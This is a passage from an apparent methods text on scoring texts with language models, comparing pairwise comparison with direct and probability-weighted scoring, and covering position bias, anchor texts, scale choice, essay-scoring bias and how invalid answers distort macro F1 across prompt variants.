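Adaptive designs try to get more information from each comparison by using the results so far to choose the next pair. The information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first text wins. This product is 0.25 for evenly matched texts, 0.09 when one text wins 90% of the time, and 0.01 when it wins 99% of the time. An adaptive design therefore starts with random pairs, estimates rough scores and then matches texts with similar scores. Schools and exam boards have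 used this method to assess student work.

Adaptive designs have two drawbacks with language models. The researcher has to send the requests in rounds instead of all at once, and irrelevant features, such as which text comes first, can most easily decide the outcome when a pair is close. Xiong and colleagues' design was sparse but not adaptive, because the choice of pairs didn't depend on earlier results.

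### Position bias, ties and circular choices

A model may favour the first or second text it is shown. Suppose it picks the first of two equal texts 70% of the time. If text A always comes before an equal text B, A will score ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher on a log-odds scale. Comparing them in both orders removes this advantage, because A wins 70% of the time when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, an average of 50%.

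For unequal texts, averaging gives the right winner but makes the gap too small. If text A would beat B 75% of the time without position bias, then with the same bias as before, A wins 87.5% of the time in first position and 56.3% in second. The average is 71.9%, which gives a gap of 0.94 instead of the true 1.10. The statistical model can instead estimate the bias directly, by adding a constant to the score of the text in first position. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) cites a 1977 extension of this kind by Davidson and Beaver, and a 1970 extension by Davidson that gives ties their own probability.

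Xiong and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders and gave each question half a win when the answers conflicted. The two answers agreed for 69% to 86% of pairs, depending on the model and the exam. Some of the conflicts may not come from position bias, because a model that chose at random would also contradict itself half the time. Counting how often the text shown first wins across all requests can separate the two explanations, since random choice would give about 50% and position bias would move the figure away from that.

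A model can choose consistently and still be wrong. On the physician assistants' exam, Gemma 3 chose the same question in both orders for 82% of pairs. But it scored only 53% at identifying the harder question, barely better than chance, with conflicting answers counted as half right. Gemma 4 was consistent for 86% of pairs and scored 65%.

Forcing a choice between equal texts also causes errors. "Just be fair to everyone" and "Stop arguing and do your jobs" express no worry about money, but a prompt that accepts only "A" or "B" makes the model choose one anyway. It may choose the longer or angrier answer, and the scores will then rank the unworried respondents by something other than worry. Thurstone didn't allow "equal" answers either, but his judges compared each pair many times, so a tie appeared as a 50% share of wins. A language model at temperature zero will usually repeat the same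 choice. The researcher can let the model answer "tie" and give each text half a win, or record the model's probabilities for "A" and "B", which should be close to 50% for equal texts.

Circular choices occur when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The model may have based one choice on how serious the problem was, another on how many problems the writer mentioned and the third on how upset the writer sounded. If each pair has been compared once, Bradley-Terry gives all three texts the same score. Some circles are expected by chance: a quarter of outcomes are circular for three equal texts, and 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.90 ≈ 11% are with the gaps of 1.10 in the earlier example. Circles suggest a problem only if they are clearly more common than the fitted scores predict. In that case, splitting the construct into narrower ones, such as the severity of the problem and the strength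 of the emotion, may help more than collecting further comparisons.

### Restoring an absolute scale with anchor texts

Adding 5 to every Bradley-Terry score changes none of the predicted probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Software therefore sets the zero arbitrarily, for example at the average or at the score of one chosen text. Suppose every answer in 2026 is more worried than its counterpart in 2025. If a researcher fits the model to each year separately and sets both averages to zero, the scores won't show the increase. Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 doesn't help, because the least worried text in the sample gets a 0 however worried it is, and adding one extreme text can change the other scores.

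Anchor texts with known scores solve this problem. The researcher includes them in the comparisons and then fits a line that converts their Bradley-Terry scores into their known scores. In this invented example, the anchors are the three labelled answers from the earlier few-shot prompt.

| Answer | Bradley-Terry score | Known score, 0–10 |
|---|---|---|
| "Just be fair to everyone" | −2.0 | 0 |
| "Groceries cost a bit more lately" | 0.0 | 4 |
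| "One more bill and we lose the house" | 3.0 | 10 |
| "My rent went up again and my pay did not" | 1.2 | unknown |

The anchors lie on the line 4 + 2z, so the rent answer scores 4 + 2 × 1.2 = 6.4. Two anchors are enough to draw a line, but at least three are needed to check whether the relationship is straight. Real anchors won't fit so neatly, and if there are only a few anchors, an error in one human score can shift the whole scale. An unworried answer that happens to lose more comparisons than "Just be fair to everyone" would get a negative score, which the researcher should set to 0.

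Anchors also reduce the number of requests needed to add new texts. A researcher can compare each text with the same ten anchors, in both orders, instead of comparing the texts with each other. A new answer then needs 20 requests, the old scores don't change, and answers from different years are on the same scale. The disadvantage is that every score depends on how the model judges those ten anchors.

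Xiong and colleagues' prediction step amounts to anchoring with many known questions. They included new exam questions in the same comparisons as 466 medical exam questions of known difficulty, then fitted a regression on the known questions to predict difficulty from the comparison scores and simple features such as question length. On 201 new questions the RMSE was 0.283, only 9% lower than the 0.311 obtained in an earlier competition on the same data by predicting the average difficulty for every question. The anchors fixed the zero and the unit of the scale, but most of the error remained because Gemma 4 ranked the questions only moderately accurately.

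### Describing each text before comparing it

Comparison can also be combined with reasoning. Wu, Tucker and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Guided Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Pairwise Comparison Scoring of Texts*, measured how much aversion tweets express towards each of the two main American parties. Before any comparison, GPT-3.5 worked through four fixed steps for each tweet. It summarised the tweet, decided whether it was mainly about Republicans or Democrats, decided whether it expressed aversion to that party, and finally stated whether it expressed aversion to the party being scored. The researchers call the tweet and these four answers together a concept-specific breakdown.

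GPT-3.5 then compared breakdowns instead of bare tweets. For example, in the breakdown of the tweet "Conservative stupidity will do that," the model has already identified criticism of conservatives, whom the prompt counts as Republicans. Reasoning once per tweet takes less computation than repeating the reasoning in every comparison. But a mistake in a breakdown affects every comparison that includes that tweet, so further comparisons can't average it out.

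The researchers used 200 tweets they had labelled themselves to write the questions, and tested the method on 500 others. They sampled 20 opponents for each tweet, which gave 10,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs and an average of 40 comparisons per tweet. GPT-3.5 explained each choice in a paragraph, and another prompt extracted the answer. Including the four questions per tweet, one scale took about 22,000 requests. A tie counted as half a win for each tweet.

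The reference score was the number of human coders, from zero to three, who labelled the tweet as averse to the party. The baseline was Wordfish, an older method that places texts on a scale by how often they use particular words. The table gives Spearman correlations with the reference score.

| Method | Aversion to Republicans | Aversion to Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Wordfish on tweets | 0.03 | 0.04 |
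| Wordfish on breakdowns | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Comparisons of tweets | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Comparisons of breakdowns | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Wordfish needs long texts or many of them, so its failure on 500 tweets is unsurprising. More informatively, breakdowns raised the correlations for comparisons by 0.09 and 0.05. These figures probably understate how well the method measures intensity, because the reference score only counts how many of the three coders saw any aversion, so a mild jab that all three noticed scores the same as a call for executions.

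Wu and colleagues also turned the scores into yes-or-no labels by counting every tweet that scored above the average as averse. Comparing breakdowns of the tweets gave an F1 of 0.84 for Republicans and 0.79 for Democrats, while comparing the bare tweets gave 0.70 and 0.67. RoBERTa-Large, a smaller model fine-tuned on 3,000 labelled tweets, reached 0.81 for both parties. Breakdowns may have helped so much because each one ends with an answer on whether the tweet expresses aversion to the party, so GPT-3.5 had in effect already labelled the tweets before it compared them. The researchers didn't report how accurate those answers were on their own, so it's unclear how much the comparisons added. They also tested only GPT-3.5 and hadn't yet examined how its choices changed with repeated requests or different wording.

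### Comparing names instead of texts

*Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (Wu, 2025), by the first author of the tweet study, used comparisons without giving the model any text to read. It scored the ideology of 123 US federal agencies with a prompt that named two agencies and asked which one "is perceived to be more liberal". The study used three open models, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 3 and Phi-4, and each judged all 7,503 pairs three times.

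The reference scores came from a 2014 survey of more than 1,500 federal executives. Llama's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.90 with them, Phi-4's 0.82 and Mistral's 0.80. The Environmental Protection Agency was at the liberal end of Llama's scale and Immigration and Customs Enforcement at the conservative end. Wu wanted to know whether ideology predicted which agencies had layoffs under the Department of Government Efficiency in 2025. Experts surveyed after the layoffs might have been influenced by them, but all three models were released before the layoffs began. On all three sets of scores, agencies perceived as more liberal were more likely to have layoffs, even after Wu controlled for budget and staff.

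These scores draw on what the models learned during training, so the agreement with the survey doesn't show that comparison extracts more from a text. The information available for scoring an agency is limited by what people have written about it, not by a passage in the prompt. The models may even have seen the survey's results, which were published in 2018. Wu warns that models may misjudge agencies that rarely appear in their training data. He also scored how far people see each agency as an institution that produces or spreads knowledge, but no survey exists to check those scores.

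A model's stored knowledge can also affect comparisons of real texts. When asked which of two senators' speeches is more conservative, the model may choose based on the senators' reputations rather than their words if the speeches include their names. Replacing the names with neutral labels and repeating a sample of the comparisons would show how many choices depended on the names, although the model may still recognise a famous speech.

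## Direct scores and pairwise comparisons tested on the same texts

In the earlier example, comparing 1,000 texts took 25 times as many input tokens as scoring them one at a time. The main reason to compare texts anyway is that language models use number scales badly. Several studies have run both methods on the same texts. In the most thorough one, comparisons gave better scores than the numbers the models printed, but probability-weighted scores generally ranked the texts at least as well as comparisons did, with a fraction of the tokens.

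### Why scores bunch together

When Licht and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to rate the negativity of campaign advertisements from 1 to 9, it answered 1 or 8 for most of them. This bunching creates ties between texts that differ. It also distorts averages, because moderately negative ads get a 1 or an 8.

One likely cause is the text models are trained on. In Dolma, a large open collection of training text, "25 percent" appears about five million times, compared with about one million for 24 or 26 percent. On scales from 0 to 100, models often choose multiples of 5 or 10. Training also doesn't explicitly push models to spread their answers out. Licht and colleagues take these explanations from earlier research and didn't test them. They found that the most common scores differ from model to model, so the models' scores agreed only moderately at best, even within one model family.

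Better models don't necessarily bunch their scores less. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two models judged descriptions of a simulated lander's flights. The stronger model ordered the descriptions more accurately than the weaker one but scored them less accurately, because it gave 274 of them a 0 and 731 a 9. Within groups, half of the pairs were tied on the stronger model's scores, compared with 2.7% when the model ranked the descriptions directly.

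Scores can also cluster in the middle of a scale. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, score 1,000 school essays from 1 to 6. The models gave a 2, 3 or 4 in 97% of cases, while human raters gave those scores to 85% of the essays. On average, the models gave 4.0 to essays that people scored 6 and 2.15 to essays that people scored 1.

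Even an accurate method would produce some of this narrowing, because the best estimate for each text is an average, and averages vary less than individual scores. The best straight-line estimate has a spread equal to the human spread multiplied by the correlation between model and human scores. The typical model in this study had a correlation of about 0.53 and a spread 0.62 times the human spread, so stretching its scores to match the human spread would increase the squared error. But the unstretched scores would badly undercount excellent essays, since the model gave the correct score to only 3% of the essays that people scored 5 or 6.

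### How the choice of scale changes scores

The numerical scale in a prompt also affects the result. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, score the same texts on 16 scales. Each scale had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, allowed decimals or only whole numbers, and was either centred on zero or had no negative numbers. The models scored 1,700 news sentences for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 online comments for toxicity.

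To compare the scales, the researchers converted a score r on a scale from a to b into

z = (r − a) / (b − a)

so that 0 is always the bottom and 1 the top. They also divided this range into thirds, called low, middle and high. Changing one feature of the scale moved the converted scores by about 0.10 on average and put about 20% of texts in a different category. The share was 8–10% for sentiment and 13–15% for political leaning, but 29–40% for toxicity.

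Negative numbers caused the most trouble in scoring toxicity. On scales that allowed decimals, the models rated 12–22% of comments highly toxic when the scale had no negative numbers, and 47–52% when it was centred on zero. The prompt assigned the lowest number to comments with no toxicity, but the models seem to have used 0 for them instead. If a model gives a mild insult a 2, for example, that converts to a low score of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, but to a high score of (2 + 5) / 10 = 0.7 on a scale from −5 to 5.

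Rounding causes part of the movement. A three-point scale of whole numbers allows only 0, 0.5 and 1 after conversion, so a text that would get 0.7 on a finer scale has to move by at least 0.2. Switching between decimals and whole numbers moved scores by 0.146 on three-point scales but only 0.078 on 21-point scales. The share of texts that changed category stayed between 18% and 20% at every scale length, so finer scales don't solve the problem. The study doesn't compare the changes with the variation between repeated runs on one scale, so some of them may also be random.

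The prompt asked the models to use the full scale, including its endpoints, but their scores still clustered at the midpoint and at whole numbers. A rubric that broke each construct into parts hardly changed how sensitive the scores were to the scale. Letting the three open models reason for longer reduced this sensitivity only slightly.

Rankings were more stable, at least for sentiment. Across all models, prompts and scales, the Spearman correlation with human ratings of the film reviews was between 0.87 and 0.95. The lowest values came from three-point whole-number scales, which force many ties. The choice of scale therefore matters more for a researcher who reports the share of toxic comments than for one who only ranks reviews. Jo and colleagues recommend using scales without negative numbers for constructs that run from none to a lot, such as toxicity or worry about money, and checking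 the main results on a second scale.

### Essay scores that are too low

A model can use a suitable scale and still score consistently too low. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models on almost 40,000 student essays from three collections. Every model's average score was too low on every collection.

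The size of the error depended on what the model was judging. In one collection, people had rated essays by learners of English from 1 to 5 on six traits. With a prompt that only named the traits, Llama-3.1-70B, the most accurate of the five models, had these mean signed errors:

| Trait | Mean signed error |
|---|---|
| Cohesion | −0.12 |
| Syntax | −0.48 |
| Vocabulary | −0.55 |
| Phraseology | −0.74 |
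| Grammar | −1.04 |
| Conventions | −1.05 |

Kucia and colleagues suggest that people forgive grammar mistakes if the meaning is clear. The prompt also left out that the writers were learning English, so the model may have held them to the standard of native speakers.

Adding the full rubric improved scoring on one task and worsened it on another. On essays that needed a single overall score from 1 to 6, it moved Llama-3.1-70B's mean signed error closer to zero, from −0.39 to −0.05. Quadratic weighted kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that weights disagreements by their squared distance, rose from 0.53 to 0.60. On the learners' essays, the full rubric moved the mean signed error further from zero, from −0.66 to −0.83, and lowered kappa from 0.32 to 0.24. The long definitions of six traits may have interfered with one another.

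A small sample is enough to detect an error that is always in the same direction. Kucia and colleagues took increasingly large samples of essays and stopped when the 95% confidence interval for the average error no longer included zero. For most combinations of model, prompt and trait on the learners' essays, five essays were enough. Five is probably too few, because such intervals are unreliable with so small a sample and stopping at the first significant result raises the risk of a false positive. Where the average error was close to zero, they needed up to 1,460 essays.

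Some newer models score too high. In the study by Rangel and Davalos, six of the 18 open models scored above the human raters on average and 12 scored below them. Mean signed errors ranged from −0.49 to +0.28, and two versions of DeepSeek-V4 differed by 0.32. The studies share one collection of essays and both GPT-OSS models, for which they report almost the same agreement with human raters. Their different findings on bias therefore probably come from the choice of models. A model can also have a small average error and still bunch its scores in the middle, as Kimi-K2.6 did with an average error of −0.01.

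### Three political constructs

Licht and colleagues tested whether pairwise comparison avoids these problems, using three sets of American political texts that people had already compared in pairs:

| Construct | Texts | Human comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Fear about immigration | 334 survey answers | 6,489 |
| Negativity | 935 Senate campaign ads | 9,489 |
| Grandstanding | 3,499 statements from hearings in the House of Representatives | 38,348 |

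Grandstanding means using a hearing to send political messages instead of asking for facts. The reference scores were Bradley-Terry scores from the human comparisons. The researchers measured accuracy on 100 texts from each set. They tested five open models from 2024 (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and three sizes of Qwen-2.5) and prompted them with either no examples or five random ones.

For direct scoring, the model rated each text from 1 to 9, and the researchers calculated the probability-weighted score. For comparison, the model judged the same pairs as the human coders. The researchers presented each pair in four versions, combining both orders of the texts with both ways of assigning the labels "Text 1" and "Text 2". In one example, the probability that the model chose a particular text was 0.996, 0.301, 0.803 and 0.651 in the four versions. The researchers used the average, 0.688, in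 the Bradley-Terry model. The first two versions differed only in the labels, so swapping the labels reversed the model's choice. Judging all 9,489 pairs of ads this way takes 37,956 requests, while direct scoring takes 935.

The scores the models printed were worse than those from the comparisons. Weighting by probability improved the direct scores for nearly every model on the ads and the hearing statements, and for most models on the survey answers. With five examples in the prompt, the weighted scores generally ranked the texts at least as well as the comparisons did. The table gives the five-example results for Qwen-2.5-72B, with errors on a scale from 0 to 1.

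| Construct | Spearman, weighted direct | Spearman, comparison | RMSE, weighted direct | RMSE, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear about immigration | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Negativity | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Grandstanding | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Direct scoring ranked the texts better on all three constructs, but pairwise comparison had smaller errors on immigration and grandstanding. The difference in ranking for immigration could be chance, since each correlation has an uncertainty of about 0.03, but the difference for grandstanding is much larger. Qwen-2.5-32B had the same pattern of errors, with 0.22 for direct scoring and 0.16 for comparison on immigration, 0.16 and 0.18 on negativity, and 0.30 and 0.19 on grandstanding.

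With Qwen-2.5-72B, direct scoring and pairwise comparison agreed with the human coders on the same share of individual pairs: 77% for immigration, 81% for negativity and 67% for grandstanding. Seeing both texts together therefore did not help the model pick the right one. Comparison may have produced a worse ranking partly because each ad or hearing statement appeared in only about 20 comparisons, which leaves some random error in its score. Each survey answer appeared in almost twice as many, and the gap in ranking was smallest there. Doubling the number of pairs for the survey answers hardly changed the results.

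The comparison method's smaller errors may partly reflect how the study defined the correct answer. The reference scores and the language model's comparison scores both came from a Bradley-Terry model, so they tend to be spaced in a similar way. Direct scores depend on how the language model uses the numbers from 1 to 9, so they could put every text in the right order and still have a large error because the spacing differs. Direct ratings by people might have been a fairer reference for error, but they have problems too. Experts' direct ratings of the ads had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the human comparison scores, lower than Qwen-2.5-72B's.

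The human comparison scores also contain mistakes. In the earlier test with four annotators, the majority sided with Qwen-2.5-72B on 41 of the 60 pairs and with the human scores on one, and the other 18 had no winner. These pairs were extreme disagreements between the model and the human scores, so the human scores are much more reliable on ordinary pairs.

For most projects, weighted direct scoring is the better starting point. It is far cheaper to run, and a researcher with some labelled texts can correct the spacing of the scores afterwards, though not their order. Pairwise comparison is more attractive when the distances between texts matter and the researcher has no labelled texts with which to correct them.

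### When examples improve the ranking but not the numbers

Adding examples can improve the ranking of texts while making their scores less accurate. On grandstanding, five examples raised the Spearman correlation of Llama-3.1-8B's weighted direct scores from 0.57 to 0.61, but the RMSE also rose, from 0.16 to 0.39. This can happen if the examples correct the order of some texts but shift all the scores up or down. A researcher who checked only the correlation would keep the examples and could report a badly wrong level of grandstanding.

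The same thing happened to a lesser extent with Qwen-2.5-72B on the ads, where the correlation rose from 0.91 to 0.92 and the error from 0.13 to 0.17. But for Qwen-2.5-7B on immigration, examples improved both measures, raising the correlation from 0.63 to 0.81 and reducing the error from 0.40 to 0.26. Choosing examples from fixed points on the scale, instead of at random, brought no consistent improvement.

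### Training a small model on comparisons

Licht and colleagues also fine-tuned smaller models on the human comparisons. Such a model reads one text and outputs a score r. For each pair in the training data, let r₁ be the score of the text that people chose and r₂ the score of the other. Training reduces

loss = −ln [exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))]

The fraction is the Bradley-Terry probability of the human choice. If the model gives that choice a probability of 0.75, the loss is 0.29. The loss falls towards zero as the probability approaches 1. After training, the model scores new texts one at a time, without further comparisons.

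DeBERTa-v3-large is much smaller than the models in the prompting tests. After training on 2,000 pairs per construct, it reached Spearman correlations of 0.89 for immigration, 0.89 for negativity and 0.73 for grandstanding, compared with 0.87, 0.92 and 0.66 for the best prompted results. For grandstanding, 500 pairs were enough to match the best prompt. The model needed more data when trained on Bradley-Terry scores instead of pairs. Human comparisons can therefore be worth collecting even when comparisons by a language model are not.

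### Averaging repeated answers

Probability weighting requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies hide or only partly reveal. GPT-4o ranked the ads well even with an incomplete list of probabilities. With five examples, its correlation was 0.92, the same as Qwen-2.5-72B's, and its error was 0.21. Licht and colleagues didn't test chain-of-thought prompts because written reasoning tends to concentrate the probability on one number.

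If the probabilities aren't available, a researcher can average repeated answers. With the earlier probabilities for the rent answer, single answers have a standard deviation of 0.78 around the weighted score of 6.7. The standard error of an average of n answers is 0.78/√n, or 0.25 for 10 answers and 0.08 for 100. For 1,000 texts of the length assumed earlier, 10 answers each would use four million input tokens, less than half as many as 20 comparisons per text in both orders would use.

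Averaging helps only if the answers vary. If a model gives one number a probability of 0.97, ten answers have a 74% chance of all being that number. Llama-3.3-70B put so much probability on a single score that even exact weighting barely changed its bunched scores, so averaging wouldn't have helped either. Researchers may also be unable to control the variation. According to Jo and colleagues, OpenAI tells users not to set a temperature when reasoning is switched on, and Google ignores custom temperatures for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite.

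The number of answers needed can be estimated from how well single judgments agree. If two judgments of the same texts correlate at r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k judgments:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two models judged six replies to each of 300 situations. Their judgments correlated at 0.36 when they scored each reply on its own and at 0.71 when they compared it with a human reply. The comparisons also matched human rankings more often, 73% of the time versus 63–69% for the scores. Reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take about seven scores per reply, or 1.6 comparisons. The formula behind these estimates assumes that errors are independent across judgments, but repeated judgments from one model share its biases, which averaging doesn't remove.

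Repeating a comparison usually adds little information. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, three runs at temperature 1 produced different choices in at most 7.75% of cases. Using the extra request to compare a text with a new one is therefore likely to be more useful.

### Tests with newer models and other tasks

Xiong and colleagues provide the clearest test with 2026 models. The six models that compared medical exam questions in pairs also rated each question's difficulty once, from 0 to 100. The table gives the Spearman correlations with the real difficulty for both methods, with 40 comparisons per question for the pairwise method.

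| Model | Doctors, direct | Doctors, comparison | Assistants, direct | Assistants, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.349 | 0.424 | 0.411 | 0.439 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.263 | 0.396 | 0.249 | 0.348 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.288 | 0.342 | 0.226 | 0.318 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.239 | 0.294 | 0.176 | 0.246 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.134 | 0.232 | 0.131 | 0.158 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.077 | 0.174 | 0.154 | 0.062 |

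Pairwise comparison did better than direct scoring in 11 of 12 cases. However, the researchers used the number each model printed and didn't weight it by probability. Their result therefore agrees with what Licht and colleagues found for unweighted scores, but it doesn't show whether weighting would have closed the gap.

Using a stronger model may close the gap with fewer requests. On the held-out test questions, single direct ratings from Claude Opus 5 reached correlations of 0.443 for the doctors' exam and 0.488 for the assistants' exam, while the regression on Gemma 4's comparison scores reached 0.425 and 0.450. The test sets had only 201 and 158 questions, too few to tell which method did better. The comparisons for the doctors' exam took 27,040 requests, whereas rating each question once takes 667.

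The gap has been much larger in essay scoring. According to *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), Shibata and Miyamura (2025) found that comparison raised Llama-3.1-8B's quadratic weighted kappa on one set of essays from 0.021 to 0.633. Kappa also penalises scores in the wrong part of the scale when their order is right, so the ranking may have improved much less than kappa did. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), the advantage of comparison over direct rating came from where the scores fell on the scale, not from their order, and it disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how generous each method was overall.

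On at least one task, pairwise comparison was worse than direct scoring even at ordering. *Story Point Estimation Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on story points, the units software teams use to estimate how much work a task will take. Without examples in the prompt, the models identified the larger of two tasks 56–63% of the time when they compared them directly. Ordering the same tasks by direct estimates was right 59–74% of the time and more accurate for every model. Adding comparisons to the prompt as examples did improve all four models' direct estimates.

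## How a prompt's effect depends on the model and the task

Tests of the same technique often disagree, partly because they use different models and texts. When the effect of one choice depends on another, statisticians call this an interaction effect. In this invented example, a researcher adds labelled examples to a prompt and runs it on two models:

| | F1 without examples | F1 with examples | Change |
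|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Model B | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |

If adding worked examples raises one model's F1 by 0.10 and lowers another's by 0.10, the average change, or main effect, is zero, even though the examples affect both models. The interaction is the difference between the two changes, 0.10 − (−0.10) = 0.20. It is harder to estimate than either change alone because it combines four measurements. If each F1 has an independent standard error of 0.03, the standard error is about 0.04 for each change and 0.06 for the interaction. With several models, this error will make some seem to gain and others seem to lose even if the technique does nothing.

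A prompt's effect can also depend on the task. In tests by Gunes and colleagues, adding examples to the prompt raised Gemini's F1 by 0.28 on survey answers but by only 0.02 on bill titles.

### Six models and four political tasks

McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, looked for such interactions by running the same prompts on six open models: Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B from 2024, and DeepSeek R1 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 3 32B and GPT OSS 20B from 2025. DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3 and GPT OSS are reasoning models. Each model labelled four sets of texts that people had already coded:

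| Task | Texts | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 1,110 contributions to debates among EU finance ministers | 1 (full approval) to 5 (full disapproval) |
| Psychological distance | 1,037 sentences from European Parliament speeches | Whether the sentence mentions environmental damage; if so, whether the damage has a specific setting; if so, whether it is near or distant |
| Economic sentiment | 420 newspaper excerpts | Positive or negative about the US economy |
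| Manifesto topic | 4,165 speeches from New Zealand's parliament | One of eight topic categories |

The researchers first compared a standard prompt with and without the codebook's examples. They then kept the examples and tried two additions. The persona prompt began by telling the model it was an expert political scientist and data annotator. The chain-of-thought prompt ended with a sentence about thinking step by step. The researchers fixed all the wording before they saw any output, so they couldn't tune the prompts to the test texts.

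Adding examples to the prompt raised macro F1, averaged over the four tasks, by 0.05 for DeepSeek R1 but lowered it by 0.04 for GPT OSS and 0.03 for Qwen 3. The average change across all six models was almost exactly zero. Personas and chain-of-thought had similarly mixed effects, and McLaren and colleagues conclude that interactions matter more than any technique's average effect.

The study's appendix also gives Cohen's kappa for every condition. Averaging it over the four tasks in the same way produces a calmer picture:

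| Change in the average | Examples, F1 | Examples, kappa | Persona, F1 | Persona, kappa | Chain-of-thought, F1 | Chain-of-thought, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.05 | −0.03 | +0.02 | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| GPT OSS | −0.04 | −0.01 | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.00 | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 | +0.01 | −0.03 | −0.10 | −0.02 | +0.10 | +0.04 |
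| Qwen 2.5 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Qwen 3 | −0.03 | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

Measured by kappa, examples made DeepSeek R1 worse, although it had seemed to benefit from them the most. Its accuracy also fell slightly on all four tasks. Gemma 3 lost the most, although its F1 score was unaffected.

### How a few invalid answers can change F1

The table gives six results for individual tasks, which help explain why F1 and kappa often disagree:

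| Model, task and addition | F1 | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, psychological distance, examples | 0.393 → 0.677 | 0.948 → 0.937 | 0.643 → 0.640 |
| GPT OSS, psychological distance, examples | 0.699 → 0.551 | 0.935 → 0.914 | 0.547 → 0.532 |
| Qwen 3, manifesto topic, examples | 0.304 → 0.160 | 0.507 → 0.488 | 0.394 → 0.370 |
| DeepSeek R1, economic sentiment, chain-of-thought | 0.713 → 0.474 | 0.729 → 0.719 | 0.426 → 0.418 |
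| Llama 3.1, psychological distance, chain-of-thought | 0.572 → 0.644 | 0.787 → 0.863 | 0.335 → 0.437 |
| Llama 3.1, psychological distance, persona | 0.572 → 0.231 | 0.787 → 0.706 | 0.335 → 0.246 |

In the first four rows, F1 changes a lot while accuracy and kappa barely change. On economic sentiment, chain-of-thought prompting lowered DeepSeek R1's F1 by a third, but the drop in accuracy amounts to about four of the 420 excerpts. McLaren and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning led the model to doubt correct first judgments, but four excerpts are too few to support that.

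A more likely cause is the way macro F1 treats invalid answers. Suppose the model answers "neutral" once, although the prompt allows only "positive" and "negative". Software that treats "neutral" as a third category gives it an F1 of 0, because no text has that reference label. If the two real categories average 0.711, macro F1 becomes

(0.711 + 0.711 + 0) / 3 = 0.474

which is exactly the reported figure. In accuracy and kappa, the same answer counts as just one more error.

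Other results fit this explanation. Chain-of-thought raised Llama 3.1's F1 on economic sentiment from 0.474 to 0.726, but its accuracy only from 0.717 to 0.733. Without examples, Qwen 2.5 had an F1 of 0.365 and an accuracy of 73% on economic sentiment, which is what two stray categories would produce. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 had an F1 of only 0.07 with 69% of its labels correct, which is impossible with only two categories. The problem also affects the study's comparison of model sizes. The DeepSeek R1 family's average F1 fell from 0.40 at 8 billion parameters to 0.18 at 14 billion, and recovered to 0.43 only at 70 billion. But its kappa on economic sentiment rose steadily from 0.36 at 8 billion to 0.47 at 70 billion.

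Invalid answers are a problem, but researchers can find them automatically and ask the model again. Labels that are valid but wrong are harder to find. F1 counts both kinds of error in one score and can give a single invalid answer more weight than dozens of wrong labels.

### What is left of the interactions

Both results for Llama 3.1 in the last two rows appear in all three measures, so stray answers alone do not explain them. But they come from the psychological distance task, where the later questions apply to few sentences. Only 112 sentences (10.8%) mention environmental damage. About 45 of those describe a specific setting, and about 15 of the 45 describe distant damage, so one different answer can change recall for "distant" by almost seven percentage points.

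Llama's gain from chain-of-thought also depends on the baseline. All the prompts in that comparison contained examples, which had lowered Llama's accuracy on this task from 0.848 to 0.787 and its kappa from 0.434 to 0.335. Chain-of-thought raised them to 0.863 and 0.437, close to their values without examples. It may have only offset the harm from the examples, but the study didn't test chain-of-thought without them.

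The researchers ran each condition once and calculated no confidence intervals, because repeating the whole grid would have taken too much computing time. The models ran at temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0, so a second run would have produced somewhat different labels. Average changes in kappa of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily be noise. The study shows that none of the three additions reliably helps, but it gives much weaker evidence that a particular addition suits a particular model.

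Examples had a small but more consistent effect on the approval task, raising Krippendorff's alpha for five of the six models, by up to 0.05. The codebook defines 1 as full approval, but the standard prompt also said that the minimum value "means lowest", which suggests that 1 means the least approval. The examples include a speech in full support labelled 1, so they may have helped by resolving this contradiction. Correcting the sentence in the prompt might have worked as well.

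### Whether the chain-of-thought prompt produced reasoning

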